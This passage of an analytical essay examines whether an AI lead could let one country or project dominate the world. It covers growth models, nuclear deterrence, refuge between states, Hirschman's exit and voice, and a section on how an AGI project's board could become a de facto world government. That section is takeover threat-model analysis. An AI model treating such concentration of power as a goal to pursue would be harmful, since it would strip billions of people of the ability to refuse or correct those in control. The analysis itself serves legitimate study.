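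A small example shows why this would matter. Let *Y* be a country's output, and suppose that it grows according to

dY/dt = 0.1Y².

Dividing by *Y* gives a growth rate of 0.1*Y*, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. If output starts at *Y*₀, then after *t* years it is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − 0.1Y₀t).

Country A starts with an output of 2 and country B with 1.

| Years | Country A | Country B | Ratio of A to B | Ratio if both grew exponentially at the same rate |
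|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 2 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 2 |

Country B nearly doubles its output in five years, but its share of the combined economy still falls from a third to less than 2%.

The equation can't hold for long, because A's output would become infinite in year five. Real growth would slow as it approached physical limits. The example also leaves out trade, copying and war, and both countries get the new technology on the same day.

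Trade makes a large difference. Suppose B forms a single trading bloc with two other countries of its size. The bloc's output is 3, so it grows faster than A, and after three years it reaches 30 while A reaches only 5. In this model, a country can outgrow everyone else only if it starts with more than half of the world's output.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson thinks an AI lead could take it past half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. He estimates that a similar increase would bring the American share to around 70%. A quarter share can't grow eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's could rise from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives about that figure. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

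No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade would be expensive. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover how to build the chip-making machines it gets from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson doesn't think this would preserve the balance of power. If a break in trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, a country with more than half of the world economy would still have more than half afterwards. It could also withdraw from trade slowly, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. If its economy were doubling every year, it would soon make up what it lost.

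Davidson finds copying a much better objection. A country behind the frontier can adopt inventions without paying to discover them, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power to answer a question. Davidson believes the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. Competitors can also train their own models on the answers of a model they rent, and engineers can take apart a robot they have bought.

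The leader would also have commercial reasons to spread its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company might earn more by helping German workers build robots in German factories than by waiting for factories at home. Those robots would build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales, as it briefly did with Anthropic in June 2026.

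Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. Davidson thinks an American-led group of allies is the most likely to try, by extending existing controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in one country might also try.

People in the excluded countries might hardly notice whether a single state or a group of allies was overruling them. The allies would have reason to worry too, because if 51 of 100 equal economies can join together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the group together. They might, but a small ally would be relying on them for its independence.

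Davidson's second argument concerns space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect much of the rest would have an economy that dwarfed everything on Earth. This wouldn't necessarily create a new imbalance, because a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only about 60% of the resources in space, unless whoever arrived first could take nearly everything.

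Space could, however, make a temporary lead permanent. Without new resources, the leader would eventually run out of things to invent and the others would catch up. But if the leader claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead, the others could match its technology and still have far less energy. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming territory in space, but the treaty would only help if somebody could enforce it.

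### When a lead feeds itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines whether an early AI lead would grow or fade. It defines a *decisive economic advantage* as one where the leader's advantages keep reinforcing one another until nothing the follower can do in time would restore the balance. The definition concerns what the leader would be able to do, whether or not it wanted to dominate anyone.

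His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader may have better AI, use it more widely or own more of the hardware it runs on. These advantages can build on one another, since better AI is worth using in more places and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. The extra income can also pay for more chips. But copying helps the follower catch up.

When chips are plentiful and AI doesn't directly speed up its own improvement, whether a lead grows or fades depends on how strongly quality and use reinforce each other and how quickly the gaps in each close by themselves. The lead grows if the two reinforcing effects, multiplied together, exceed the two closing rates multiplied together, and fades if they fall short. In one of Sytsma's scenarios, the reinforcing effects are 0.05 and 0.1, and each gap closes at a rate of 0.25 a year. The lead fades because 0.05 × 0.1 is less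 than 0.25 × 0.25. In another, the reinforcing effects are both 0.9 and the gaps close at 0.2, so the lead grows even though rivals are copying quickly, because 0.81 is far greater than 0.04.

Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower within twenty years. At a hundredfold gap, if the leader spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending. In the remaining simulations the gap kept growing, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years.

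The most important value is whether a lead in AI quality makes further improvement faster. Sytsma's range for it is mostly positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have included this effect. Of those, 1,942 produced a hundredfold gap, or nearly four in five. Without the effect, only 82 of about 1,500 runs did, or roughly one in twenty. To set the top of the range, Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would survive copying. The result therefore depends heavily on the same uncertainty that troubled Davidson, and it does not mean that dominance has a 50% chance.

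The simulations are more informative about timing. Once the leader was five times richer than the follower, Sytsma let the follower respond by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and slowing its construction of new hardware. A medium-strength response prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of cases if AI was not accelerating its own improvement, but in only 6.2% if it was. Rome's neighbours also had their best chance to respond early on, before the need was obvious.

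Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that its owners can keep it under control. He also leaves out alliances, the traditional way to restore a balance. This omission and the assumption of control probably make dominance look too easy.

### War and nuclear deterrence

A country can't overrule a nuclear-armed one just by being much richer. France's economy is about a tenth the size of America's, but the United States couldn't occupy France without risking its own cities. To remove that risk, it would have to destroy France's nuclear weapons before launch, shoot down any that were launched, or block the order to fire.

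AI might help with all of these. It could search satellite images for mobile launchers and underwater recordings for submarines, guide missile defences, and find ways into military networks. If AI did this well enough, the leading state could threaten a nuclear state much as it now threatens one without nuclear weapons.

But "well enough" means nearly perfect. Suppose a country keeps 200 warheads on submarines. The leader destroys 90% of them in a surprise attack and shoots down 90% of the rest. Two warheads still arrive, and few governments would accept losing two cities to win a dispute. The leader also couldn't rehearse the whole attack, so it would have to trust a system that had never faced a real enemy. Its rivals could also build decoys or more missiles.

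AI could make nuclear deterrence more dangerous long before it made deterrence useless. A government that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack might prepare to launch them at the first warning, or allow junior commanders to fire if they lost contact with the capital. These measures would preserve the balance but raise the risk of accidental nuclear war. States without nuclear weapons would have less protection, because a state that led in AI might be able to defeat them with better drones, planning and cyberweapons well before it could safely threaten a nuclear power such as France.

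### How big the lead is, and what rivals could do about it

China's best openly downloadable models are only a few months behind the strongest American ones. How much this gap matters depends on the pace of progress. Sytsma cites an estimate that better software has the same effect as doubling computing power every six months. At that pace, a rival six months behind gets half as much out of the same computing power. If AI research made software improve four times as fast, the same delay would leave the rival getting only a sixteenth as much.

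There is some evidence that AI progress is speeding up. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The estimate covers one company. A national lead would grow only if foreign competitors, who can also use AI for research, did not speed up as well.

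A rival could close the gap quickly by stealing a trained model, which is a file that a spy can copy, but it would still need enough chips to run the model. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips could run about a tenth as many copies, and would have less computing power for training the next model. Theft would therefore do more to close the gap for a rival that already has plenty of chips. Chip controls could preserve the leader's advantage over other countries even after they had stolen the model.

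The leader depends on other countries for hardware too. The most advanced chips are made with Dutch machines, and most of them are made in Taiwan. While this lasts, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments have bargaining power, even though neither has a leading AI company. This dependence also gives the leader a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and outsiders would lose some of their protection if it succeeded.

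Rivals could also use force. A government that expected to lose its ability to resist would have a reason to act while it still could, by corrupting a training run, cutting the power to a data centre or, in the extreme case, bombing it. Forethought deliberately sets military intervention aside, so Davidson's conclusions describe what would be economically possible if no state used force. The threat of sabotage might persuade the leading state to share its technology or slow down. But a rival would have to guess how close that state was to dominance, and a wrong guess could start a war between nuclear powers.

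Most governments would prefer that others take that risk, which is how balances of power failed in the ancient world. The country leading in AI could also offer an unusually good bribe. It could give friendly countries access to its models, along with the resulting medical research and economic growth, and cut off any country that joined an alliance against it. Each government might be right to accept, since refusing alone would leave it poorer without stopping the leader. Massinissa made a similar calculation when he helped Rome against Carthage, and Hume wrote that he was forging his own chains.

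## Many independent states

A country much too weak to balance a great power can still refuse its requests. In 1985 New Zealand refused to let an American destroyer into its ports because the US Navy would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand, but New Zealand kept its policy even though no coalition had come to its aid.

*Plurality* exists when there are several states and each can refuse the others, meaning it can turn down an important demand and still govern itself. Plurality doesn't require a balance of power. It survived the 1990s, when the United States had no equal, because most governments could still refuse the United States on most things.

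Counting every state with its own flag overstates the number of independent states. Ukraine and Belarus had seats at the United Nations from 1945, although both belonged to the Soviet Union and voted with it. East Germany had its own government, but it was a Soviet satellite, and Soviet troops crushed the uprising there in 1953. Members of a federation have real powers, but they must obey the central government on the matters it controls. Massachusetts had no slavery in 1850, but after Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act that year, federal officers could seize people who had escaped to Boston and send them back south. Many fugitives therefore went on to Canada.

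### Refuge, comparison and containment

The most famous account of refuge comes from the English historian Edward Gibbon, in *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire in the Age of the Antonines* (1776). Gibbon thought Europe's division into independent states did a great deal for liberty. A modern tyrant had to consider the example of other rulers, the advice of his allies and the intentions of his enemies. Anyone he persecuted could cross a border and find safety, a new career and the freedom to complain. Rome filled the known world, so once one man controlled the empire, it became "a safe and dreary prison for his enemies". Gibbon wrote that resistance was fatal and that "it was impossible to fly".

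The kings beyond the Roman frontier depended on the emperor's protection and would gladly have handed over a fugitive to keep it. Gibbon also believed that people had never been happier than under the good emperors of the second century. But he worried that their happiness depended on one man's character, and the Romans had nowhere to go when a bad emperor followed.

Refugees also need a country willing to admit them. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, accepts that a local tyranny is less terrifying than a global one, because other countries can press for change and take people in. But they can't take people in if their borders are closed. In 1939 Cuban and American authorities turned away the *St. Louis*, a ship carrying Jewish refugees from Germany, and it had to return to Europe.

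Independent neighbours also let people compare ways of governing and thinking. In *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences*, Hume held that nothing was better for learning than a group of neighbouring states that traded and talked with one another. Rivalry made each try harder, but Hume put more weight on how small territories limit power and reputation. A large government can oppress one distant province without the others noticing, and each province is afraid to rebel alone. A famous thinker can similarly silence doubt across an empire. The French were devoted to Descartes' philosophy until other Europeans found its weak points, and Newton's harshest critics were foreigners. Hume thought nobody in China dared to question Confucius. Chinese scholars argued much more than he supposed, but his point about foreign critics doesn't depend on China.

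The economist Bryan Caplan makes a political version of the argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He asks why the worst regimes of the twentieth century didn't last longer. Caplan thinks reform came because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Senior officials had seen for themselves that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. Bad results can't explain the reforms, because Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their subjects starved, and reform came later, when conditions were better.

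A totalitarian regime can cut off contact with the outside world, as North Korea did. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate in safety. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he admitted that the figure involved guesswork.

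His evidence is thin, as he acknowledges. There have been few totalitarian regimes, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc basically counts as one observation. He also thinks ordinary dictatorships have much less to fear from comparison with other countries, because many keep their people reasonably prosperous, so a rich autocracy can let its officials travel.

Comparison works better when there are more states and they differ. The three superstates in George Orwell's novel *1984* hold one another in check, but all three are equally miserable and their officials never see anything better. Caplan observes that secession would be the main danger to such an order, since each new country raises the chance that at least one will liberalise.

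Finally, plurality can provide *containment*, meaning one state's mistakes do most of their damage at home. The famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward killed about 30 million people in China, but nobody in Japan starved because of it. When Deng Xiaoping later wanted China to grow, the country had richer neighbours to learn from.

Suppose any government has a 5% chance of making a ruinous mistake in a given generation. A single world government then has a 5% chance of ruining everybody. If there are twenty states of equal size, and each decides independently, one of them on average will make such a mistake, so each person's risk is still 5%. But the chance that all twenty will is practically zero, and the states that avoid ruin can take in refugees and help rebuild.

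But a mistake that spreads, such as releasing an engineered virus, harms everybody even if only one state makes it. The chance that at least one of the twenty states does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Having many independent states is therefore good protection only against mistakes whose harm stays within the state that made them.

### Did division help Europe?

Hume noticed that seas, rivers and mountains break up Europe more than any other continent he knew, and thought this was why learning had flourished there. The historian Walter Scheidel gives a modern version of the argument in *Escape from Rome* (2019). After the western Roman Empire fell, nobody rebuilt an empire on the same scale in Europe, whereas successive dynasties reunited most of China. In Scheidel's view, Europe's failure to reunite opened the way to modern prosperity. Power was split between competing states, and within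 them between rulers, churches, cities and parliaments, so nobody could shut down every experiment.

Columbus is the usual example. After the king of Portugal rejected his plan, he took it to Spain. When the Ming court ended China's great ocean voyages in the 1430s, its admirals had no other court to ask for support.

Division alone doesn't explain the timing of Europe's growth, because Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before it pulled ahead. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as well off as the richest parts of Europe until the eighteenth century, and that Britain then had the luck of convenient coal and access to land in the Americas. India and Southeast Asia also had competing states for long periods without producing an industrial revolution. Division may have been necessary for Europe's growth, but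 it wasn't enough. It also contributed to deadly wars, and the Thirty Years' War alone may have killed a fifth or more of the people in the German lands.

The case for tolerating inherited borders is that people under a bad government had somewhere to flee and a better example to point to, whether or not division into many states made anyone rich.

### The case for a single government

In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant calls the existence of separate states a state of war in itself, unless a federation prevents the fighting. He still preferred it to one universal monarchy. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. His prediction of despotism may now be more plausible than his prediction of collapse, since AI administrators could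 help a despot hold a large empire together.

People who want a world government start from the problems of having many governments. Independent states fought the two world wars, which killed tens of millions of people. (A single government does not guarantee peace, though. The Taiping Rebellion killed at least 20 million people inside the Chinese empire.) Independent states also neglect problems they share. A country that burns coal gets all the electricity but suffers only a small part of the damage to the climate. Cabrera (2017), in *Global Government Revisited*, adds that states favour their own citizens, however unequal the states' resources, and concludes that securing basic rights for everyone will probably require a democratic world government eventually. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, replies to those who dwell on the dangers of government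 that anarchy is dangerous too.

According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), world government was then returning to mainstream scholarship as an idea, and the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt had called it "inevitable".

Some democratic theorists reach similar conclusions from the boundary problem. In a paper in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022), Robert Goodin asks why anyone thought that voters should live near one another. He answers that neighbours used to affect one another far more often and more deeply than strangers did, so geography was a good stand-in for affected interests. Now that people regularly affect others on the far side of the world, the same reasoning supports giving some of them a vote. Abizadeh starts instead from the coercion of foreigners at the border, and concludes that the demos is "in principle unbounded".

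A worldwide demos would end the regress in the boundary problem. If every adult on earth belonged to one electorate, it could decide who should vote on Irish unity, and nobody could complain of being excluded. This would be a strange way to settle the matter, since hardly any of the voters would ever have been to Northern Ireland, but the electorate would be entitled to settle it.

Neither theorist wants to abolish smaller units. Abizadeh accepts several arguments for having borders, including the danger of a world tyranny and the fact that each person's influence shrinks as a polity grows. He demands that citizens and foreigners decide together who controls those borders. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, expects global democracy to begin modestly, as democracy did inside countries. Rulers there accepted limits on their arbitrary power and had to answer to a few other people long before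 everyone could vote. He argues that once rulers have to answer to somebody, the group they answer to almost never shrinks.

Opponents reply, correctly, that nobody outside a world state could correct its errors. But democracies correct most of their errors from inside. Americans banned alcohol in 1920 and allowed it again in 1933 without foreign help. The reply is much stronger for errors that destroy the means of correction. Once Hitler was dictator, he faced no serious internal opposition, and Caplan argues that only crushing military defeat removed the Nazis. If a world state became a similar dictatorship, there would be no foreign armies to defeat it. A world state might also be harder for voters to monitor. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* argues that voters who know too little about their national governments would do even worse with a global one.

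Bostrom objected to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. A reader who replied to Caplan on Econlib (2005) offered one reason, which is that would-be dictators like to claim emergency powers against a foreign enemy, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Similarly, Orwell's three superstates use their endless war to keep up enthusiasm at home.

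So independent neighbours can strengthen tyranny as well as weaken it. Caplan answers that a world government would almost certainly begin as a democracy, but would have at least a modest chance of turning totalitarian, with no free country left to act as a safety valve. This seems right, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a world government might make wars rarer and might also make the loss of democracy permanent, and nobody knows how likely either is.

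Even somebody who favours a world government would have good reason to oppose a national AI project that came to dominate the world. Cabrera, Goodin and Abizadeh all want institutions that include people who are now shut out, but the project would remove the protection that independent states provide without giving foreigners a vote.

### How an AGI project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sets out how this could happen without anyone intending it. The argument has four steps.

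1. Somebody has to decide what the AGI will obey. The most obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and the systems it goes on to build.
2. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that it soon leads to *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human.
3. The project gets so far ahead that, unless others stop it quickly, it has a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence.
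4. From then on, the project decides what happens to everybody else. It could give power back, perhaps by publishing its models, but only if it chose to.

Forethought presents this as unfinished work and one possibility among several. Progress might hit bottlenecks, or competitors might catch up. The argument also assumes that the project can make its AI do what the board wants, and it depends on how fast AI improves, how long that pace lasts, and how much of the work the project can do without outside suppliers. Forethought considers an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, fairly likely, but admits that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated it would be.

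The opening step would function as a constitution, though it looks like an engineering detail. In an ordinary state, a president who gives an illegal order needs thousands of officials and soldiers to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. If the AGI does their jobs and obeys the board, the board's instructions settle who rules before any foreign government has lost a battle. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls it a tall order for a regime to dominate much of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and social change. This has been difficult partly because regimes needed so many people to help.

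Whether the project could become a world government also depends on who owns it. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government starts with far more force and can take it over. A national government has no such authority above it, but other countries might still threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make advanced chips, until it shared the model. Such pressure would be harder to apply if several governments owned the project together, since they would be stronger, might control the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer possible opponents outside.

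Forethought nevertheless prefers a coalition of democracies to a single government, because the other members could resist if one turned authoritarian. That is a good reason for people inside the coalition, but the countries that might have refused the project on behalf of people outside it now own the project.

Forethought suggests that leaving some countries out might do fairly little harm in the long run. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only by about ten. This is a fairly sensible way to measure moral variety, because the first hundred million people will probably hold most of the views that the rest do, but it is a poor way to measure political exclusion. If Nigeria were outside the coalition, a Nigerian farmer would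 gain representation only when it was extended to all eight billion.

Caplan doubted that this route to world government was realistic. Bostrom had suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest of the world, and Caplan replied that modern communications would spread the breakthrough long before then. His objection is strong if progress is slow, but at the speed Forethought considers, a monopoly of a few months might be enough to subjugate other countries.

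### Flags without the power to refuse

A dominant project could leave every other state in place. It would have little reason to run Portugal's schools or collect its rubbish, and the Portuguese would probably cooperate more readily if they kept their parliament, flag and seat at the United Nations. The project would only need Portugal to give way when the two disagreed about something that mattered to the project.

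In that world, refuge would still work for some people. A Belarusian dissident could flee to Portugal as long as the project had no interest in Belarusian politics. But an engineer who had leaked the project's secrets would, like a Roman exile, have nowhere safe to go. If Portugal's hospitals, tax office and power grid all ran on AI that the project could switch off, its government would depend on the project much as Gibbon's dependent kings depended on Rome. Few governments would let their hospitals shut down in order to protect one foreigner.

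Under a dominant AI project, people could still compare states, but only within the limits the project allowed. Soviet satellites also differed from one another. In 1968 Moscow tolerated Hungary's market reforms, but when Czechoslovakia relaxed censorship that year, the Soviet Union sent in tanks to end the experiment. People in the bloc could compare the systems Moscow permitted, but they had to look outside the bloc to see a country that had rejected Soviet control altogether. A dominant AI project would remove that comparison too, because no country would be outside its control.

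Containment, which keeps one state's mistakes from harming others, would weaken the most. Portugal could still make its own mistakes about pensions without harming anyone else. But if every government took advice from the same AI, a flaw in that AI would lead them all to make the same mistake. The twenty separate 5% risks would become a single 5% risk shared by every state.

Forethought proposes that countries outside the project should receive large benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty, partly so that they don't steal the model or attack. The benefits are plausible, because a superintelligent project could provide them. Credible assurances are harder, because a promise is normally credible only if someone can punish whoever breaks it.

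### What middle powers can do

Several smaller powers are trying to keep some ability to refuse. In 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open language model that anyone can download. South Korea has backed domestic companies to build national models, and the European Union plans to support very large AI computing centres.

These programmes can be useful without matching the best American model. When the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two models in June 2026, a ministry running an adequate model on its own computers could have kept working. Even a mediocre replacement might greatly reduce the harm to a country that loses access to somebody else's AI. Downloading a foreign open model may give much of the same protection for less money, because its makers can't take back copies already downloaded.

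This independence is incomplete. Apertus is Swiss, but its engineers trained it on chips from the American company Nvidia, so a ban on chip sales could stop Switzerland from building a good successor. A model that keeps the ministries open also wouldn't stop a superintelligent opponent. National programmes are therefore most useful if the leader's advantage stays fairly small. If it becomes very large, a country may get more protection from supplying something the leader can't do without, as the Netherlands does with chip-making machines.

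Countries could also pool their efforts. A European project would have far more money, talent and computing power than a Portuguese one, and the bloc might be able to refuse a demand that no member could refuse alone. Caplan worried that this kind of union would leave the world with fewer independent states. By 2008 he thought that Western and Central Europe had moved perhaps halfway to a regional government, and he expected other regions to copy it. His worry has less force if the members would otherwise lose their independence anyway. A fugitive would be better protected by one European government that can refuse to hand him over than by twenty-seven that can't. But a single government's mistakes would affect all twenty-seven countries at once.

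## The ability to leave

A fugitive can use another country's protection only after getting there. The ability to leave has three parts, which people often confuse. The first is the legal right to go. Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone may leave any country, including their own, but North Korea lets almost nobody out. The second is a place that will let you in. The Declaration gives nobody a right to settle in a foreign country of their choice, so an Afghan farmer with a valid passport may have nowhere to go. The third is a threat to leave that rulers care about. A retired clerk with a passport and a Spanish visa could leave tomorrow, but her government might welcome her departure because it would save on her hospital bills.

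People who move benefit from having the right to leave and a country to go to. People who stay can also benefit, because a government that is afraid of losing them has a reason to treat them well. But the ability to leave does little for people whom a border wrongly excludes. For example, farmers downstream of a foreign dam gain nothing from being free to leave their own country, unless they want to move to the country with the dam.

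### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, who fled Germany in 1933, distinguished two responses to discontent. *Exit* means leaving, and *voice* means staying to press for change. People usually stop going to a restaurant they dislike, but argue when they dislike how their family spends Christmas. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) applies the distinction to governments.

Hirschman began with societies that were very easy to leave. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who found their chief too demanding, or too bad at finding food, joined another band. Hirschman thought that such easy exit helped keep large states from forming. But where lords were already powerful, abundant empty land gave them a reason to enslave workers who would otherwise have left.

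Once states had formed, their subjects could move their money more easily than they could move themselves. Merchants in early modern Europe used bills of exchange, written orders to pay a sum somewhere else, to send wealth abroad without leaving a trace. Montesquieu believed that this forced kings to govern more wisely, because sudden confiscations no longer worked. Adam Smith wrote that a landowner has to be a citizen of the country where the land lies, but the owner of capital is "properly a citizen of the world" and can take it away from a burdensome tax, along with the jobs it paid for. Hume, however, complained that the people who held Britain's public debt could enjoy their income anywhere and had no ties to the state.

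By 1978 Hirschman saw capital flight as a serious threat to reform. Rich people were moving their money out of countries that planned to tax them more or share the benefits of growth more equally, so capital flight, which had restrained tyrants, now restrained elected reformers too. The largest countries suffered less from this because the owners of capital had nowhere better to go and had to stay and argue.

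Exit can also weaken voice. Many of the Europeans who sailed to America before the First World War, including socialists and anarchists, might otherwise have caused trouble at home. Hirschman cites a study of Italy that found the socialist vote was lower where more people had emigrated. Yet many European governments were extending the vote in those years. Hirschman suspects they felt safer doing so after so many discontented people had left, though he has no direct evidence.

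Hirschman compares how Ireland and East Germany responded to losing people at an alarming rate in the 1950s. East Germany built the Berlin Wall to stop people from leaving. In Ireland, where about 15 of every 1,000 residents left each year in the late 1950s, emigration became an election issue, and in 1958 the country adopted a plan to develop the economy and keep people at home. Far fewer people left in the 1960s, although Hirschman notes that Britain's economic troubles may have been part of the reason.

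### East Germany

East Germany at first let people go freely. In the dozen years after 1949, it lost 2.7 million people, about 15% of its population (Michel, Miller and Peters, 2023, *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*). Young and well-educated people were especially likely to leave. The Wall closed the last easy route in August 1961. Between then and November 1989, 787,000 people still reached the West, according to Stiftung Berliner Mauer's *Flight & Division*.

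East Germans had an advantage that few other emigrants have, because West Germany regarded them as its own citizens and let them in. Their main obstacle was their own government, which let about 25,000 people a year leave legally after 1961. Michel and colleagues studied a random sample of more than 500 emigration applications and found that officials were more likely to approve people who had actively opposed the regime. Erich Mielke, who ran the secret police, asked why the state should hold on to political prisoners who were "eating our food". Pensioners were also more likely to be approved, while professionals were less likely. According to one file, the loss of a doctor or nurse would harm the sick.

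If opposition alone had earned people an exit visa, everyone who wanted to leave would have had a reason to start opposing the government. So officials also punished applicants with surveillance, job loss and sometimes prison, and they treated active opponents worst. Only the most determined carried on. The government used exit, which people usually think of as a protection for dissidents, to get rid of them and keep a quieter population.

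The drawback of this method was that each approved exit usually led to one or two new applications, according to an internal government report. In May 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria, and East Germans could leave without asking their own government. Thousands more crowded into West German embassies in Prague, Warsaw and Budapest. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* reports that more than 220,000 people had left by the time the Wall fell on 9 November.

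As people left East Germany, those who stayed held larger and larger demonstrations, so exit does not always weaken voice. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), Hirschman describes flight and protest bringing down the regime together, after decades in which people had mostly treated them as alternatives. Pfaff adds in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* that the mass departure gave protesters a focal point, an event that strangers could gather around without anyone organising them. Exit plausibly weakens voice when dissidents leave quietly, one family at a time, and strengthens it when everybody can see people leaving.

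### A game between a citizen and a government

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turn Hirschman's idea into a game between a citizen and a government. The government has already taken a benefit worth 1 from the citizen, perhaps by raising a tax or removing a civil right. The citizen moves first and has three choices.

- She can leave. She gets *E*, her payoff from exit, and the government keeps the 1 it took.
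- She can stay and keep quiet. She gets 0, and the government gets 1 + *L*, where *L* is what it gains from having a loyal citizen.
- She can use her voice, which costs her *c*. The government then either gives the benefit back or ignores her. If it gives the benefit back, she ends with 1 − *c* and the government gets *L*. If it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving, which gives her *E* − *c* and the government 1, and staying, which gives her −*c* and the government 1 + *L*.

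"Loyal" in this game only means that she carries on as before, though she may hate the government. Exit includes emigrating, but also moving savings abroad, taking a child out of a public school, or voting for the opposition.

Solving the game means working backward from the end. A citizen whom the government has ignored will leave only if *E* is above 0. If she won't leave, the government can ignore her and collect 1 + *L*, which is more than the *L* it would get by giving way. If she will leave, the government must choose between keeping the 1 it took and keeping her loyalty, and it gives way only when *L* is above 1. Clark and colleagues call a government with *L* above 1 *dependent*, because it values the citizen's loyalty more than what it took from her. So voice works only if *E* > 0 and *L* > 1. Even then, the citizen will complain only if 1 − *c* is at least *E*.

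| *E* | *c* | *L* | What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | She complains and the government gives way | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | She leaves without complaining | 0.3 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | She stays and keeps quiet | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | She leaves, although the government would have given way | 0.9 | 1 |

When *E* is 0.3 and *L* is 1.5, the citizen complains and wins back her benefit of 1, minus 0.2 for the effort of complaining. If *L* drops to 0.4, the government would rather keep what it took than keep her. Complaining before leaving would get her only 0.1, so she leaves immediately and gets 0.3. If *L* returns to 1.5 but *E* falls to −0.1, the government needs her as much as it did in the first case, but it can ignore her because she won't leave. Complaining would only leave her 0.2 worse off.

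East Germany before 1989 fits this last case. Most observers thought the regime was stable and didn't much need its people, who rarely protested. Clark and colleagues think it had needed them all along, which is why it built the Wall. When Hungary opened its border, *E* rose above 0 for many East Germans at once. They protested in the streets, and the government gave way.

A government that can think ahead will not take from people it needs who could leave. The people with the most influence may therefore never have to emigrate or protest, so nobody can measure the influence of exit by counting those who do. The Wallenberg family reportedly controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s, and its motto means "to be, not to be seen".

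The protection covers only the citizens a government depends on, and the government can still prey on the rest. Between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments exploited most of the population but looked after the industries that used sophisticated technology, whose skilled people had other options.

In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa objects that the game starts after citizens have solved the problem of organising themselves, which he considers the heart of politics. He thinks people organise best when they are trapped. If a dictator raises the price of water fivefold, nobody can stop drinking it, so many people have a reason to protest together. Governments don't know how much their subjects will put up with, but they can learn it from the first small protests and back down before a revolt. On his account, governments respond most when leaving is very easy or impossible. They respond least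 in between, where, for example, some parents who would have complained about the schools have sent their children elsewhere and the others have given up.

Schoppa is right that people who can't emigrate sometimes win, and he admits that the idea of a weak middle zone still needs testing. But the protesters in his example frighten the dictator because he needs people to work, pay taxes and obey orders. If he didn't need them, he would still learn from the protests that people were angry, but he would have much less reason to care.

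In a working democracy, people can also vote out a government instead of leaving the country. Leaving is therefore most valuable to people whose votes don't count, and to permanent minorities like the 40% in Miller's case.

### Can exit excuse a border that nobody chose?

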